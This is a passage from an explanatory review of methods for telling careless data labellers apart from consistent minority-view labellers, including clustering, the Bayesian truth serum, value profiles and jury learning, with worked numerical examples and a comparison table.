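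In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use this kind of pattern to group labellers. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of people from the items both have labelled, and treat 1 − kappa as the distance between the two. K-means clustering then puts people who are close together into the same group. In a collection of Nigerian Pidgin texts, for example, 11 labellers formed groups of three, three and five. Each item gets a majority label from each group, and models learn from all of these labels.

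The researchers tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They report that it gave more accurate classification than using a single majority vote or modelling each labeller separately. However, they scored the results against majority-vote labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the models represent minority views better.

Belay and colleagues don't rate labellers, but a developer could use the groups to rate them by comparing each person with the rest of their group. In a large enough group, Amina would match her group's majority about 90% of the time. Jonas would match the majority group's answers 58% of the time.

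The method needs labellers to have many items in common. If two random clickers share only ten items, chance typically moves their kappa about 0.3 away from zero, which can create false groups. The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary, because it equals the smallest number of labels on any item. A dataset with at least three labels per item may therefore get three groups regardless of how many views its labellers hold.

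A shared misreading is harder to deal with. If five people all treat 1 as the best rating, they agree closely with one another and look just like a minority with its own values. To tell the difference, someone has to read the items on which the group disagrees with everyone else.

### Predicting people from their other answers

Another approach works even if no two people label the same items. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, give a language model ten of a person's labels and have it predict the rest. If the F1 score of the predictions is below a threshold, they treat the person as inconsistent and remove them. The idea is that a person with settled views is easier to predict than a careless one, even if nobody else shares those views.

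With a threshold of 0.45, the method removed about 30% of the labellers from one collection of online comments rated for offensiveness and 45% from another. That is a lot, given that the organisers of DICES removed 15% of their raters for poor work.

The researchers then used the same language model to predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. It did better with the labellers kept by *ARTICLE* than with those kept by CrowdTruth, which measures agreement with others. For Democrats in the first collection, the F1 scores were 0.696 and 0.669 respectively. The comparison is biased towards *ARTICLE*, because its filter had already removed the people whose labels the model predicted poorly.

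Different language models flagged similar people. Each model flagged its lowest-scoring half of the labellers as inconsistent. When two models were compared, 60–68% of the people flagged by either were flagged by both. Choosing the halves at random would give 33%.

One of the paper's examples shows how the method can go wrong. A labeller marked as offensive a comment that opposed government control of abortion but hinted at disapproval of abortion and called the protests ridiculous. The same labeller accepted a comment that defended abortion rights and insulted religious conservatives. Dutta and colleagues consider these answers inconsistent because both comments oppose government control, but a committed supporter of abortion rights might give the same answers every time.

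There may also be little evidence about each person. In the first collection, comments came in sets of 20, so a person who labelled one set was judged on ten predictions. Judging people by how predictable their labels are can also miss carelessness, because someone who marks everything as offensive is perfectly predictable.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a summary of the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model uses this profile to predict the person's other ratings.

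On the four large datasets studied, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. They also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in a survey of political opinions. In DICES, sorting people into just two profiles kept 60% of the information. The two profiles differed mainly in overall sensitivity to toxicity, and each included a mix of demographic groups. This is somewhat reassuring for gold scores, since a moderate difference in strictness lowers a group's score only slightly on a balanced gold set.

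Sorensen and colleagues designed profiles to represent differences between people, not to check their work. A developer who judged a labeller's work by how much the profile improves the predictions would be misled. The table shows the average loss for the joke labellers, where the loss on each answer is −ln(probability the model gave it). The calculation assumes that without a profile the model predicts the average answers of careful labellers, 30% of whom belong to the minority, and that each profile describes the person's habits perfectly.

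| Labeller | Loss without profile | Loss with profile | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority taste | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Amina | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Jonas | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The profile improves predictions for Jonas almost as much as for Amina, because knowing that someone answers nearly at random also helps. The remaining loss is better for telling carelessness from disagreement, since Amina's is as low as a careful majority labeller's, while Jonas's is close to 0.69, the loss for a coin toss.

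Someone who misreads consistently also passes this check, and the profile may then describe values that the person doesn't hold. Sorensen and colleagues warn that different values can fit the same ratings, so the model may infer the wrong ones. They also raise a privacy concern, which is especially serious when an employer could infer its workers' religious or political views from their labels.

### Rewarding answers without an answer key

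Manyika and colleagues propose paying labellers by peer prediction. In a simple form of this, two labellers earn a point if they match on an item they have both seen, minus the rate at which their answers to different items match. Two people who both give the same answer to every item earn nothing, because their answers to different items always match too. Random clickers also earn nothing on average.

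With randomly chosen partners, a careful majority labeller in the joke example would earn about 0.24 points per item, Amina 0.14 and Jonas 0.05. These scores separate Amina from Jonas better than gold scores do, because she is sometimes paired with someone who shares her taste. She still earns less than an equally careful majority labeller.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, can remove this disadvantage. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer earns

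information score = ln(actual share who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

An uncommon answer earns a positive score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If xₖ is the actual share who gave answer k, and yₖ is the share the person predicted, it is

prediction score = Σ xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ)

This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

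The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of labellers dislike a joke, with equal probability. Someone who dislikes the joke has some evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, they expect 34% of labellers to dislike it, while someone who likes it expects 22%. If everyone else answers honestly, the information scores are as follows.

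| | Answer "dislike" | Answer "like" |
|---|---|---|
| Score if 40% dislike it | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| Score if 10% dislike it | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| Average expected by someone who dislikes it | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Average expected by someone who likes it | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of labeller do best on average by answering honestly. Someone who answers by tossing a coin would average −0.11, and someone who always answers "like" would average −0.02.

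The method can help a well-informed minority. In the Python example, suppose Tom and a colleague run the code and choose the working response, while Maya and four others choose the broken one. If those five expect 10% of people to choose the working response, and Tom and his colleague expect 30%, the actual share of 29% is surprisingly high. Tom's answer scores 0.74 and Maya's scores −0.16.

But Tom would earn the same 0.74 if he and his colleague had misread the instructions and nobody expected it, because the score measures whether an answer is more common than predicted, whatever the reason. The guarantee of honesty also requires many respondents with the same initial beliefs, but preference projects often have only three to five people per item. Labellers who coordinate their answers and predictions could manipulate the scores. Asking for predictions also takes time that people could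 spend on more labels.

### Asking for reasons

Asking labellers for their reasons can reveal a misreading that consistency tests miss. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently. The researchers suggest interviewing 10–20 labellers to find such differences. A written reason such as "B is more comforting" could reveal them more cheaply.

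In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI collected reasons in a more structured form. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four responses to each. They then rated six criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this), and could also write their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the response should give arguments on both sides, and another was that it should take a clear, one-sided position.

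Language models removed irrelevant, unclear or contradictory criteria and non-answers such as "+1", leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full dataset preserves conflicts between the remaining criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version favours the dominant views.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one of two responses, an individual preferred that response a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria predict individual choices only modestly. They matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

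The researchers didn't use the criteria to check labellers, but a developer could test whether each person's rankings fit their own ratings of the criteria. Suppose Amina gives 9 points to avoiding religion, 4 to wordplay and 2 to brevity. A short pun about a priest earns 6 points by her criteria, and a short joke about the weather earns 11. If she ranks the weather joke higher, her ranking fits her criteria. Over many items, the rankings of a careless labeller such as Jonas would fit his ratings little better than chance. This test checks each person's consistency without showing them the same item twice.

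Labellers may invent reasons to justify a choice they made carelessly. This is a particular risk in *CoVal*, where they ranked the responses before rating the criteria. The suggested criteria can also influence what labellers say matters to them. If developers judge labellers by their written reasons, poor writers will be at a disadvantage.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels instead of people by clustering written reasons with similar meanings. They then train a model to give well-calibrated predictions for each group, so that predictions of 70% come true about 70% of the time. Their version for preference data also divides the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number u for each group, much as Shejole and colleagues multiply it by each labeller's β. A larger u makes the group's choices less predictable. Grouping labels suits Amina, because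 she can belong to the majority on most jokes and to a minority on jokes about religion. But a large u could mean that people in the group are careless or that they find the choice difficult.

### Choosing whose labels count

Once a developer has identified a genuine minority view, they still have to decide how much influence to give that view. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes this decision explicit by having the developer choose how many jury seats each group gets. According to Belay and colleagues, the system models each labeller using details such as gender, race and political affiliation, and selects jurors from different groups. It then predicts how these jurors would judge a new item and combines their judgements.

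Suppose 12 jurors judge a joke about religion, and each juror votes with their group. The joke passes by eight votes to four if four jurors share Amina's view, and fails if seven do. Log-odds weights based on the contested gold set would give Amina's minority about 6% of the total influence, or less than one seat in 12, even though nobody chose that figure.

Jury learning doesn't detect carelessness. A simulated juror based on Jonas would vote almost at random, so the developer still has to screen labellers first. The predicted votes can also be wrong. When Sorensen and colleagues used 100 value profiles to predict how much people would agree on individual items, the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation. Choosing jurors by demographic group is also a problem, because members of the same group often disagree. A developer could choose jurors by their views instead, but would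 then have to decide which views deserve a place on the jury.

The developer could sensibly screen people using both gold items with settled answers and repeated contested items. The gold items would catch people who consistently misread the instructions, and the repeated items would catch people who are careful only when there is a right answer. Amina would probably pass both checks, and Jonas would probably fail both. The developer could ask people for their reasons before dismissing them.

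The table shows how the methods treat four kinds of labeller. Only the careful labeller with a minority view should pass.

| Method | Random clicking | A constant answer | A consistent minority view | A consistent misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold on settled items only | Detects it | Detects it if the correct answers vary | Passes | Detects it if the gold items test the misread instruction |
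| Gold with a range of accepted answers | Detects it slowly | Misses it if the answer is usually in range | Passes if the range includes the view | Detects it only when answers fall outside the range |
| Repeated items, with sides swapped | Detects it | Detects always clicking one side, but not always giving the same rating | Passes if the view is settled | Misses it |
| Inconsistency ratio | Usually detects it | Can't give a score, because the ratings don't vary | May fail | Misses a reversed scale |
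| Comparison within agreement groups | Detects it with enough shared items | Usually detects it, because kappa is near zero | Passes if enough others share the view | Misses it if a group shares it |
| Prediction from the person's other answers | Detects it with enough answers | Often misses it | Passes if the model understands the view | Misses it |
| Simple peer prediction | Detects it over many items | Detects it | Passes, but earns less | Misses it if many share it |
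| Bayesian truth serum | Detects it over many items | Detects it over many items | Passes if the view is more common than predicted | May reward it if several people share it |
| Reasons or criteria | Detects it unless the reasons are invented | Usually detects it | Passes, and the reasons explain the view | Often detects it |
| Jury learning | Doesn't test for it | Doesn't test for it | Keeps the view, with as many seats as the developer chooses | Doesn't test for it |
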